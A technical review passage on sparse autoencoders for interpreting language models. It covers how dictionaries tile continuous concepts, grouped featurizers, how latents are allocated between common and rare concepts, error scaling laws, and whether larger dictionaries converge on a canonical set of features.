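The encoder may explain why training didn't produce latents that each cover a narrow patch of the sphere. A ReLU latent is active when the activation's component along the latent's encoder direction exceeds a fixed threshold. That threshold can select a narrow patch if all points have the same strength, but if strengths vary, the patch widens as the strength rises. A latent that responds within 20 degrees of its direction at strength 0.5 responds within 76 degrees at strength 2, so patches that are narrow for weak activations overlap heavily for strong ones. This is a conjecture, and it would not apply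 to TopK, which compares latents with one another instead of with a fixed threshold. For TopK, the evidence for $2d$ comes from Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic test, where the result held only while the budget was large enough.

Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength the more realistic case because earlier work had observed it in language models. They leave open whether their result holds for a feature that is low-dimensional but ripples through many other dimensions.

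### Latents for continuous concepts in Llama

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tests how SAEs represent continuous concepts in a real language model. It distinguishes compact capture, where one small group of latents represents the concept, from two kinds of tiling. In shattering, each region of the concept has its own latents, with little overlap. In dilution, several latents cover each region and neighbouring regions share some of them, so the whole concept takes far more latents than it has dimensions, often about ten times as many.

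The researchers first studied 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each activation combined four of them. They trained SAEs with 512 latents and varied only the number active at once, from 3 to 25. The SAEs captured the shapes most compactly with about four active latents. With fewer, each shape was broken into pieces covered by different latents, and with more, it was spread across extra latents. The experimenter's sparsity setting alone therefore changed the number of latents per shape. Even the best setting couldn't reconstruct all the shapes exactly, because four of them span about ten dimensions on average and only about four latents were active at a time.

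The main experiment used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained SAEs of five designs, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and examined nine concepts, including colour, temperature, age and the days of the week. For each concept, they picked latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the concept spans, so they classified these SAEs as diluted.

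For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that respond to the last digit, so they activate every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, where much of this work took place, gives an example with temperature. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the scale, and another, labelled as extreme heat and its effects, is active at the other. An auditor reading the labels would count two concepts, although the temperature activations lie along a single curve.

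These results don't show what share of a dictionary's latents are such fragments, because the researchers chose concepts they expected to be continuous. They also took most of the activations from template sentences, such as one stating today's temperature. In the synthetic data they knew exactly what each shape contributed to an activation, but in Llama they could not separate a concept from everything else that varies across the sentences. Some of the extra latents may therefore belong to other features, and the gap between these counts and $2d$ may be smaller than it looks.

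### Near-duplicate directions

If many latents tile a ring, neighbouring ones must point in similar directions. The cosine between neighbours is 0.87 for 12 evenly spaced latents and 0.98 for 32. Michaud and colleagues looked for this pattern in the SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues released for layer 12 of the smaller Gemma 2 model. They compared each latent's direction with the most similar other direction in the dictionary. These cosines were higher than for random directions, but few were extremely high.

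In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one dictionary of about 262,000 and found that the neighbour was always dead, meaning it never activated across more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters. The researchers suggest that training may have started to tile a feature with latents and then killed those that came too close together. They found more near-duplicates in an SAE for Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, where a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 latents had a very similar neighbour. Some of these may be plain copies, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

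The Gemma measurement is good evidence against very fine tiling of curves, at least on a large scale, but weaker evidence against tiling in general. Eight dimensions have room for 240 directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart (a cosine of at most 0.5), so an SAE could use 240 latents for one eight-dimensional feature without any near-duplicates.

Latents for the same feature can also point in different directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* took the three leading latents for each of colours, days and temperature, and compared five similarity measures for sorting them back into their groups. Cosine similarity between directions failed and measures based on which latents are active together worked best, because two latents that span a plane may be perpendicular, and latents at opposite ends of a curve need not be similar.

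Dalili and Mahdavi used looser criteria for similarity on two published SAEs. For Mistral-7B, they linked latents with a cosine of at least 0.5, and for GPT-2 they used a standard clustering method. They then divided the number of latents in each cluster by the number of dimensions that hold 80% of the cluster's variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2, while equally spread directions with no redundancy would score between 1.25 and 1.5. The redundancy is therefore modest, and much closer to two latents per dimension than to the hundreds that the covering theorem requires when one latent must represent each point by itself.

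### Counting groups instead of latents

If several latents jointly represent one feature, an obvious remedy is to count groups of latents instead. Dalili and Mahdavi propose a subspace-aware SAE, which divides its latents into groups of equal size. For each input, it keeps the few groups with the largest overall scores and sets the rest to zero. Latents in an active group can take any positive or negative value without a sparsity penalty. Another loss term discourages each group from using more dimensions than necessary. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single idealised feature, the loss is lowest when one group represents the whole feature.

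They compared this design with an existing SAE on the months of the year at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. They counted a latent or group as month-responsive if it was active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month's name and on fewer than 1% of background tokens. The existing SAE had 77 month-responsive latents, and this design had 8 month-responsive groups. Two of the groups accounted for 67% of the selected groups' activity on month names, while the 12 most prominent latents accounted for 28% of the selected latents' activity. Within the dominant group, the average positions of the 12 months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

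The model also uses these directions. In prompts that call for a month, the model gave month names a probability of 86%. Removing the subspace of the group that best detects months cut this to 41%, while removing the next-best group's subspace barely changed the original probability.

Comparing 77 latents with 8 groups makes the difference look larger than it is. Each group contains eight latents, so the groups have 64 directions in total, which is close to 77. The two dictionaries also differed in width (65,536 latents against 32,768) and in the average number of active latents (285 against 80), and different thresholds would have given different counts. Even the grouped method needed eight groups for what a person would call one concept.

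Grouping also reduced accuracy on GPT-2. Dalili and Mahdavi trained several SAE designs with the same width, data and sparsity, then put the reconstructed activations back into the model. They scored the model's predictions on a scale from 0%, for activations set to zero, to 100%, for the original activations. The grouped SAE scored 98.7% and the ordinary ones 99.6% or 99.7%, so grouping lost three to four times as much. In a smaller dictionary with only 30 latents active, the grouped SAE scored 95.8% and the ordinary ones about 98.7%. The grouped SAE may therefore need fewer units partly because it allows more error. This objection doesn't apply to the months, because on Mistral-7B the grouped SAE scored slightly higher than the existing one (95.1% against 94.1%).

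In return, a single group captured more of a concept. On GPT-2, a classifier that read one group of six latents identified which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, with 86.2% accuracy. A classifier that read up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE reached 68.9%.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced a similar design for image models, the block-sparse featurizer, whose blocks are small groups of directions. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested it on 128 known synthetic features, half straight lines and half curved shapes. The best-matching block reproduced 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for the best-matching latent of an SAE of the same size. That comparison favours blocks, since a single latent can't reproduce a two- or three-dimensional shape. When Jerpelea and Ananthram grouped the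 SAE's latents after training, the SAE's figure rose to 65%.

Blocks split features too. Across ten training runs, a feature took one block, took two, or remained poorly recovered even with eight. Every feature took exactly one block in at least one run, so the shapes did not require splitting. Splitting occurred even when the featurizer had exactly as many blocks as there were features. When two blocks shared a feature, they usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of it instead of different regions. A new selection rule, which makes overlapping blocks compete for the same feature, raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90% in a harder version of the test. In real image models, most features were still split among several blocks.

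*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects in images as stand-ins for concepts, so its dictionary depends partly on an outside choice of categories. Blocks can also merge features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three separate straight-line features in one three-dimensional block, and their attempts to have training sort features into blocks of suitable sizes failed. A count of groups, like a count of latents, can therefore be too high or too low.

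## How latents are shared between common and rare concepts

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and any that represent common concepts, such as the months of the year, are unavailable for rarer ones. Auditors often care most about concepts that are rare in ordinary text, such as the synthesis of a particular nerve agent. Whether such a concept gets its own latent depends partly on how often it occurs and how many latents the common concepts take up.

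### The allocation model

Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as the division of a budget, adapting a model that Ari Brill published in 2024 to explain how neural networks improve with size. Suppose that feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and that $n_i$ latents serve it. Let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average loss on that feature when it is present, counting both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. An ideal SAE with $N$ latents then solves

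$$\min_{n_1,n_2,\dots}\ \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i n_i=N$$

The loss splits in this way only under strong assumptions. Each latent must be active only when its own feature is present and must point within that feature's subspace, and different features must have perpendicular subspaces. The errors on different features are then also perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squares add up to the total squared error. Real SAEs violate these assumptions through absorption and overlapping directions. Michaud and colleagues accept this mismatch to get a model they can solve.

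In the simplest case, a feature is either off or on at strength 1. When it is on, its loss is 1 without a latent and $\lambda$ with one, and further latents don't reduce it. A latent for feature $i$ therefore reduces the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency, so it is best to give one latent to each of the $N$ most frequent features. The number of latents then equals the number of features found, though not the number that exist, and a larger dictionary adds the next most frequent ones. If frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss that further latents could still remove falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Researchers see this kind of power law when they train wider SAEs.

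The outcome changes if common features can keep using extra latents. Suppose that every feature's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$. At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain, so the marginal benefit is the same everywhere:

$$\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}=\text{constant}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n_i\propto i^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

A feature counts as found if this formula gives it at least one latent. When $\beta$ is below $\alpha$, $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ over all features is finite. Each common feature then keeps a fixed share of the dictionary however large the dictionary becomes, and $n_i$ drops to 1 at a rank proportional to $N^{1/\gamma}$. The number of features found is

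$$D(N)\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

When $\beta$ is above $\alpha$, the common features' shares shrink as the dictionary grows, and $D(N)$ rises in proportion to $N$.

Take $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$. The exponent is $1.05/1.5=0.7$, so ten times as many latents find $10^{0.7}$, or about five, times as many features. Solving for the actual numbers, with the number of latents treated as continuous, gives:

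| Latents | Features found | Average latents per feature found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7,500 | 130 |
| 10 million | 38,000 | 270 |
| 100 million | 190,000 | 530 |

The most frequent feature alone takes up about a third of the latents in every row. Extra latents reduce its loss slowly, since with $\beta=0.05$ it takes about a million latents to halve the loss on one feature. But that feature occurs so often that even small improvements on it reduce the total loss more than a first latent for a rare feature would.

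A single feature whose loss falls slowly can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most frequent feature has such a loss, all the others are discrete, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. With $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. Setting the marginal benefits equal with $\beta=0.05$ gives nearly the same number, 2.9 million. The other 97 million latents all represent the most frequent feature and together remove about 60% of its loss.

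### Whether trained SAEs behave this way

Michaud and colleagues leave this open because they don't know $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. For features that vary in strength, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, so these features could not absorb millions of latents.

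The estimates of $\alpha$ are indirect. One uses the exponent for how fast language models improve with size, on the speculative assumption that it reflects how often different features are useful. Published values are 0.07 and 0.34. If $\beta$ is 0.05, ten times as many latents would yield 9.6 times as many discovered features with the first value and 6.1 times as many with the second.

Michaud and colleagues also took two of the SAEs released by Lieberum and colleagues and ranked the latents in each by how often they are active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell with rank to the power −0.74 in the SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in the one with 32,000. They read this as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, but the power in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would put $\alpha$ between −0.43 and −0.26. The number of features discovered would then keep pace with the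 SAE's width for any positive $\beta$. This is weak evidence for the harmless case over the pathological one, because the decline may be steeper among rarer latents, and tiling and absorption can distort the frequencies.

The model's assumption that each latent serves one feature also needs checking. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built synthetic data from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies meant to resemble those in language, and trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents on it. An SAE with too few latents can lower its squared error by blending several features into one latent, which partly reconstructs features that have no latent of their own. In the best SAE design, latents detected their best-matching features with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88. Supervised classifiers trained on the activations to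 detect the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.97.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) nonetheless assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* offers some theoretical support, with a proof that even an undersized dictionary approximately recovers the most prevalent features if such features exist, the sparsity setting suits them, and the data let the SAE tell them apart. So learning in order of frequency looks like a fair approximation, but the latents are less pure than the allocation model requires.

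### What the Claude dictionaries left out

The best-known measurement of which concepts get latents comes from the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet that Templeton and colleagues published in May 2024. The wider dictionaries had far more dead latents, so from the narrowest to the widest, the number of live latents grew about 11-fold while the width grew 32-fold.

| Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
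| 1 million | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | about 65% | 12 million |

To see whether a concept had a latent, the researchers gave the model a phrase that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model wrote explanations of what those latents respond to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that mentioned only mid-century physicists did not count, but one that also emphasized Feynman narrowly qualified.

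Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many areas, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. An auditor who treated that dictionary as a complete list of the model's concepts would have wrongly concluded that the model had no concept of the other 40%. The test could have missed latents that were not among the top five or that had poor explanations, so the true share may be somewhat higher than 60%.

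Templeton and colleagues then examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data, though this worked badly for a few words, such as "lead". Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones seldom did. In each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents, which for the largest dictionary is a little less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

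They suggest that this may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one. Zipf's law corresponds to $\alpha=0$ in the allocation model. If the features were discrete and $\alpha$ were 0.5, the threshold would fall as $N^{-1.5}$, and the rescaled curves for the smallest and largest dictionaries would be a factor of 3.4 apart. The curves nearly coincide, which is evidence against discrete features with $\alpha=0.5$.

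The Claude threshold does not rule out wasted latents. When common features absorb most of the dictionary, the rarest feature found has a frequency proportional to $D(N)^{-(1+\alpha)}$, which works out to $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. With $\beta=0.05$, this is almost indistinguishable from $1/N$, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The threshold is therefore compatible with 12 million alive latents representing about 12 million features, or far fewer.

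### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

Templeton and colleagues infer that finding a latent that uniquely represents a concept occurring once in a billion tokens should take a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. That is more than 80 times as many as in their largest dictionary. If 65% of the latents were dead, as in that dictionary, the total width would need to be nearly 3 billion. This estimate is a rough guide at best, because it extends the measured trend by about two orders of magnitude and the trend comes from four categories of concrete nouns.

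Their test for dead latents, which uses a sample of 10 million tokens, would also misclassify some working latents as dead. If occurrences are independent, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens is missing from 99% of such samples, so a latent that detected it perfectly and responded to nothing else would almost always count as dead. Even a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens would be missing from 43% of samples. Most real latents also respond to related text, which makes this error less likely, but the share of latents counted as dead in a sample of this size still isn't a reliable measure of wasted capacity.

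A concept without its own latent may still be present in the activations an SAE reconstructs. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, an SAE could represent New York City by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state. Neither latent's description would mention the city. Finding a latent labelled with a concept therefore supports the claim that the concept is present, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is absent.

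How often concepts need several latents depends on the SAE's design. Zhang and colleagues looked for the combination of latents that best identified each of 15 concepts in photographs and restaurant reviews. In ReLU SAEs, several latents together identified 13 of the 15 concepts better than any single latent did. When the comparison also included TopK SAEs, a single TopK latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15.

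*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that, for photographs of birds with labelled attributes, groups of latents matched the attributes better than single latents did in all four SAE designs tested. But no latent was dedicated to purple underparts, which very few of the birds have, and none of the four images retrieved for that attribute showed it. The scores of an untrained SAE also rose steadily as its width increased from 128 to 4,096. A wider dictionary has more latents to choose from, and some will match by chance, so an auditor who searches through combinations of latents needs a similar untrained baseline for comparison.

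### Rare concepts need data as well as width

Newer work helps to explain why an SAE would have a frequency threshold at all. One reason is that the training data may not contain the concept. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, note that a feature with frequency $p$ is absent from $U$ independent activations with probability

$$(1-p)^U$$

Training repeatedly on the same activations can't supply a feature that none of them contains. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, the probability that no activation in the sample contains it is 73% with 320 million activations and 28% with 1.28 billion. These figures assume that activations are independent, but those from the same document are not, so the risk of missing a concept that clusters in a few documents is higher.

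Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with a total of 1.28 billion training tokens, varying how many were distinct and how many were repeats. The smallest number of distinct activations that came within half a percentage point of the best explained variance was between 20 and 40 million for 16,000 latents and between 160 and 320 million for 128,000. At every width, this is about 1,200 to 2,400 distinct activations per latent, which fits Templeton and colleagues' expectation that the data needed would grow in proportion to the number of latents.

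If a rare concept also needed 1,200 examples, one that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about 1.2 trillion tokens of training data. OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4, one of the largest published, was trained on 40 billion tokens, which would include the concept about 40 times. The comparison is loose because rare features hardly affect explained variance and nobody has measured how many examples one latent needs. For the same reason, a set of activations that is large enough by Koriagin and colleagues' criterion may be much too small for an auditor.

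Under ordinary training, an SAE learns a rare concept slowly, even when the data contain it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the average training signal for a latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature is active. Under plain gradient descent, a feature that is a thousand times rarer takes at least a thousand times as long to learn to the same relative accuracy. Adam, the optimiser that many SAEs use, only partly compensates for this. In a simplified analysis of 16,384 features with Zipf-like frequencies, the slowest direction still takes at least 128 times as long to learn as the fastest.

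Vafaii and colleagues designed a training method that divides out the frequency. They tested it on the *SynthSAEBench* data, using 16,384 latents for the 16,384 features so that each feature could have its own latent, and scored detection of the rarest quarter separately. Their method beat every SAE they compared it with. They also trained SAEs on activations from the smaller Gemma 2 model and used single latents to classify text. Widening the dictionary from 16,000 to 524,000 latents raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points with their method and by about 0.6 with two standard designs. Their method also computes the scores differently, so the optimiser may not account for all of the improvement. But the results suggest that the frequency threshold depends on the training method, and that Templeton and colleagues' rule of one over the number of alive latents may not hold for other methods.

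An auditor can also make a rare concept more frequent by narrowing the text the SAE is trained on. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes SAEs specialised in one subject, such as a branch of science, to reach rare concepts without billions of latents. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of general text, and only within a subject that makes up a thousandth of that text. In text on that subject, it occurs once in a million tokens, which is above the threshold for the largest Claude dictionary. This works only for subjects the auditor thought of in advance.

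### Scaling laws and the error that remains

Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, and researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to this improvement. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss fell roughly as a power of the computing budget. As the budget grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 until they stopped improving. They found that the error depends on both the number of latents $n$ and the number $k$ active at once:

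$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k}+e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

Here $L$ is the unexplained share of the variance. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't contain $n$.

| Latents | Unexplained with 32 active | Unexplained with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 25% | 20% |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 20% | 18% |

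If the formula holds, two thirds of the error at 16 million latents with 32 active would remain however wide the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues had not expected the formula to need a term for this remaining error. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure and, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which an SAE can hardly compress.

The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error. A larger dictionary for a larger model can therefore reflect an attempt to keep the error constant, and isn't by itself evidence for a comparison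 claim.

Koriagin and colleagues fitted a similar ceiling for Llama, at 76% of the variance with 32 latents active on average. A JumpReLU SAE with only 32,000 latents, about 100 of them active, slightly exceeded this figure. The ceiling therefore depends on the sparsity setting as well as the model.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used linear regression to predict an SAE's error vector from the original activation. They called the part the regression could predict linear error, and the rest nonlinear error. In middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models they studied, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew when L0 was held fixed. Only the linear error shrank, so they reason that it must include the features that larger dictionaries go on to learn.

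For layer 20 of the larger model, with about 60 latents active, the unexplained share of variance for a dictionary of width $W$ was close to

$$0.186+2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

The nonlinear error made up 0.122 of this. At a width of one million, the formula gives 22% unexplained. Of that, about 12 percentage points are nonlinear error, about 6 are linear error that remains at any width, and wider dictionaries would recover only about 3.

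Engels and colleagues also tested whether linear and nonlinear error differ. They trained new SAEs on each, and the one trained on nonlinear error had a higher loss and less interpretable latents, which suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features. But when they put each part back into the model, both affected its predictions in proportion to their size, so an auditor can't dismiss the nonlinear part as harmless noise. Larger SAEs also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

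The 3 percentage points of variance could account for many missing concepts, and the number depends on how rare those concepts are. By the earlier estimate, a feature present on one token in ten thousand accounts for about 0.01% of the variance, so 3 percentage points would cover about 300 such features, or about 30 million features that each occur once in a billion tokens.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tie the remaining error to the shape of the set of activations. They analysed all 844 SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues released for the residual streams of two Gemma 2 models, covering 68 layers. For each layer, they fitted the rate at which error falls as SAE width increases, and estimated how many dimensions the activations locally fill and how sharply the set curves. Increasing width helped less in layers with more dimensions and greater curvature.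 Dimension and curvature also predicted the rate in blocks of neighbouring layers left out of the fit, explaining 83% of the variation in one model and 96% in the other. Formulas that used only a layer's depth predicted it less well.

Curvature and dimension tend to increase together in these models, so Zaher and colleagues varied them separately in 150 synthetic shapes with 4 to 16 dimensions. Among shapes with at least seven dimensions, dimension was the main predictor of how fast error fell with width. Curvature was the main predictor of the error left at the largest width, 4,096 latents. The SAEs rebuilt flat shapes almost perfectly, as expected, because they had 32 active latents and a flat shape of 16 dimensions needs at most 16. A curved shape can extend into many more dimensions than it locally fills, so 32 latents may not be enough to reconstruct every part of it.

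The Gemma models provide weaker evidence about the remaining error than about the rate. Zaher and colleagues could estimate an error floor for only six layers, because the others lacked SAEs of enough different widths. Within each model, the layers with more curvature and more dimensions had higher floors. The amount of training also differed between widths in the released SAEs, which could distort the trend.

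In principle, the error need not persist in an infinitely wide dictionary, and Zaher and colleagues don't claim that it would. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents could have one for each activation and reconstruct it with that latent alone, but would reveal nothing about the model's structure. The covering argument shows how slowly the error can approach that limit. If activations fill $m$ dimensions and one latent is active at a time, the squared error falls roughly as $N^{-2/m}$. With $m=100$, going from 16,000 latents to a million would reduce it by only 8%, which would be hard to distinguish from the roughly constant nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured over the same range.

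## Whether larger dictionaries settle on a fixed set

A growing dictionary might reach a size at which its latents match the model's own features and further growth adds nothing, long before it has one latent for each activation. That size would be a natural answer to how many features a layer has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found no sign of such a fixed set in two language models. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that larger dictionaries recover more and more of a fixed set, starting with the most frequent features.

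Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents between dictionaries and atomicity by taking latents apart.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

The first method, SAE stitching, copies a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one for the same layer and measures the change in reconstruction error. A drop in error means the latent supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise means the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the combined one now adds it twice.

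Leask and colleagues did this with eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. Trying every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they classified latents by similarity. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the highest cosine between its direction and any direction in the smaller one. They called the latent novel if that cosine was 0.7 or below, and otherwise called it a reconstruction latent, meaning a redundant one. In the second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel relative to the smallest.

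An earlier account of the work, by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the effect of adding each of the 1,536 latents by itself:

| Highest cosine with the smaller dictionary | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (redundant) | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all the novel latents reduced the error, but so did about a third of the supposedly redundant ones. Bussmann and Leask call the similarity threshold separating the two groups somewhat arbitrary. For two of the Gemma 2 dictionaries, latents stopped reducing the error at a lower similarity, and Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 instead. The number of novel latents therefore depends on a threshold that experimenters have to refit for each model.

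One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the squared error by almost 10%. Differences between training runs can't account for most of the novel latents, since 94% of latents had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7 when the two dictionaries were the same size.

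These results show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, which is consistent with a fixed set of features, because a dictionary too small for the set has to leave some out. The redundant latents are harder to reconcile with a fixed set. When Leask and colleagues replaced latents in the smaller dictionary with groups of their redundant counterparts, the error usually rose and the number of active latents almost always fell, so the redundant latents made the code sparser without adding information. Some of them resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents.

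### Taking latents apart

To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and was trained on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, with about four meta-latents active per direction. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

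They then gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, while guessing would have been right for 20%. The meta-latents also pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and replacing the meta-latents with that dictionary's latents made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. These results make latents in large dictionaries look like mixtures of latents from small ones.

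The mixtures are far from exact, as the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. It had 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 latents, too few to represent whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. That difference could itself be a feature.

A latent from a small dictionary can also be decomposed into latents from a larger one. Peng and colleagues took a latent that responds to several senses of "transform" from a dictionary of 4,096 latents, and approximated its direction as a mixture of 17 latents from a dictionary of 131,072. The largest components were latents for the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, the idea of change, electrical transformers and matrix operations. In this case the small dictionary's latent looks like the mixture, so a good decomposition doesn't show by itself which latents are the basic parts.

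### Three colours and three shapes

Leask and colleagues use the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes to show how a dictionary can end up with latents for mixtures of features rather than for single features. Suppose every input is one coloured shape, and each colour and each shape has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the rest. Six latents, one per colour and one per shape, reconstruct every input exactly, and so do nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square".

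| | Six simple latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active per input | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of scores | 2 | 1.41 |
| Share of the squared length lost if only one may be active | 50% | 0% |

The nine are sparser by every measure, even though colour and shape are independent and the model represents them separately. This effect, called composition, can fill a very wide dictionary because combinations far outnumber concepts.

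The result depends on colours and shapes being either fully present or absent. If a square can be faintly or strongly blue while its shape stays equally clear, the activations for blue squares fill a wedge between the two directions instead of lying along one line. The two simple latents can reconstruct this wedge exactly, but a single latent can't. As with the circle, an L1 penalty would still reward extra latents inside the wedge, but a rule that merely allows two active latents would not. Differences in how feature strengths vary and how training enforces sparsity explain much of the disagreement about a fixed set.

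### Why optimal dictionaries break up hierarchies

Nested concepts cause two further problems, splitting and absorption, which *Tree SAE* (2026) distinguishes from composition. A dictionary that splits punctuation has latents for commas and for question marks but none for punctuation in general. Under absorption, a latent for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because that word has its own latent. Bussmann and Leask mention an example of splitting in GPT-2, where a dictionary with 768 latents has one for the days of the week and a dictionary with 49,152 instead has latents for individual days.

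Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that this is what an L1 penalty rewards. In an optimal dictionary, no latent can be active only when another one is, unless the two point in the same direction. A short calculation shows why. Let "dog" have direction $a$ and score $z_a$, and let "labrador" have direction $c$ and score $z_c$. For any small $\delta$,

$$z_a\,a+z_c\,c=(z_a-\delta z_c)\,a+z_c\,(c+\delta a)$$

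The right-hand side produces the same activation with a lower score for "dog" and a "labrador" direction tilted slightly towards "dog". Scaling the tilted direction back to length 1 raises the labrador score by about $\delta z_c\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $c$. The total of the scores therefore changes by about

$$-\,\delta z_c\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

This is negative unless the directions coincide, so the loss falls without reducing accuracy. The step is possible because every labrador is a dog. If labradors sometimes occurred without dogs, the dog score would have to go below zero on those inputs, and an SAE's scores can't be negative.

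Repeating the step leads either to absorption, where a "dog" latent does not activate on labradors, or to splitting, where each breed has its own latent and none covers dogs in general. Both are further reasons why a missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. *C²R* (2026) attributes both problems to the sparsity term, which scores each input separately, so nothing in the loss rewards using the same latent for "dog" across all texts about dogs.

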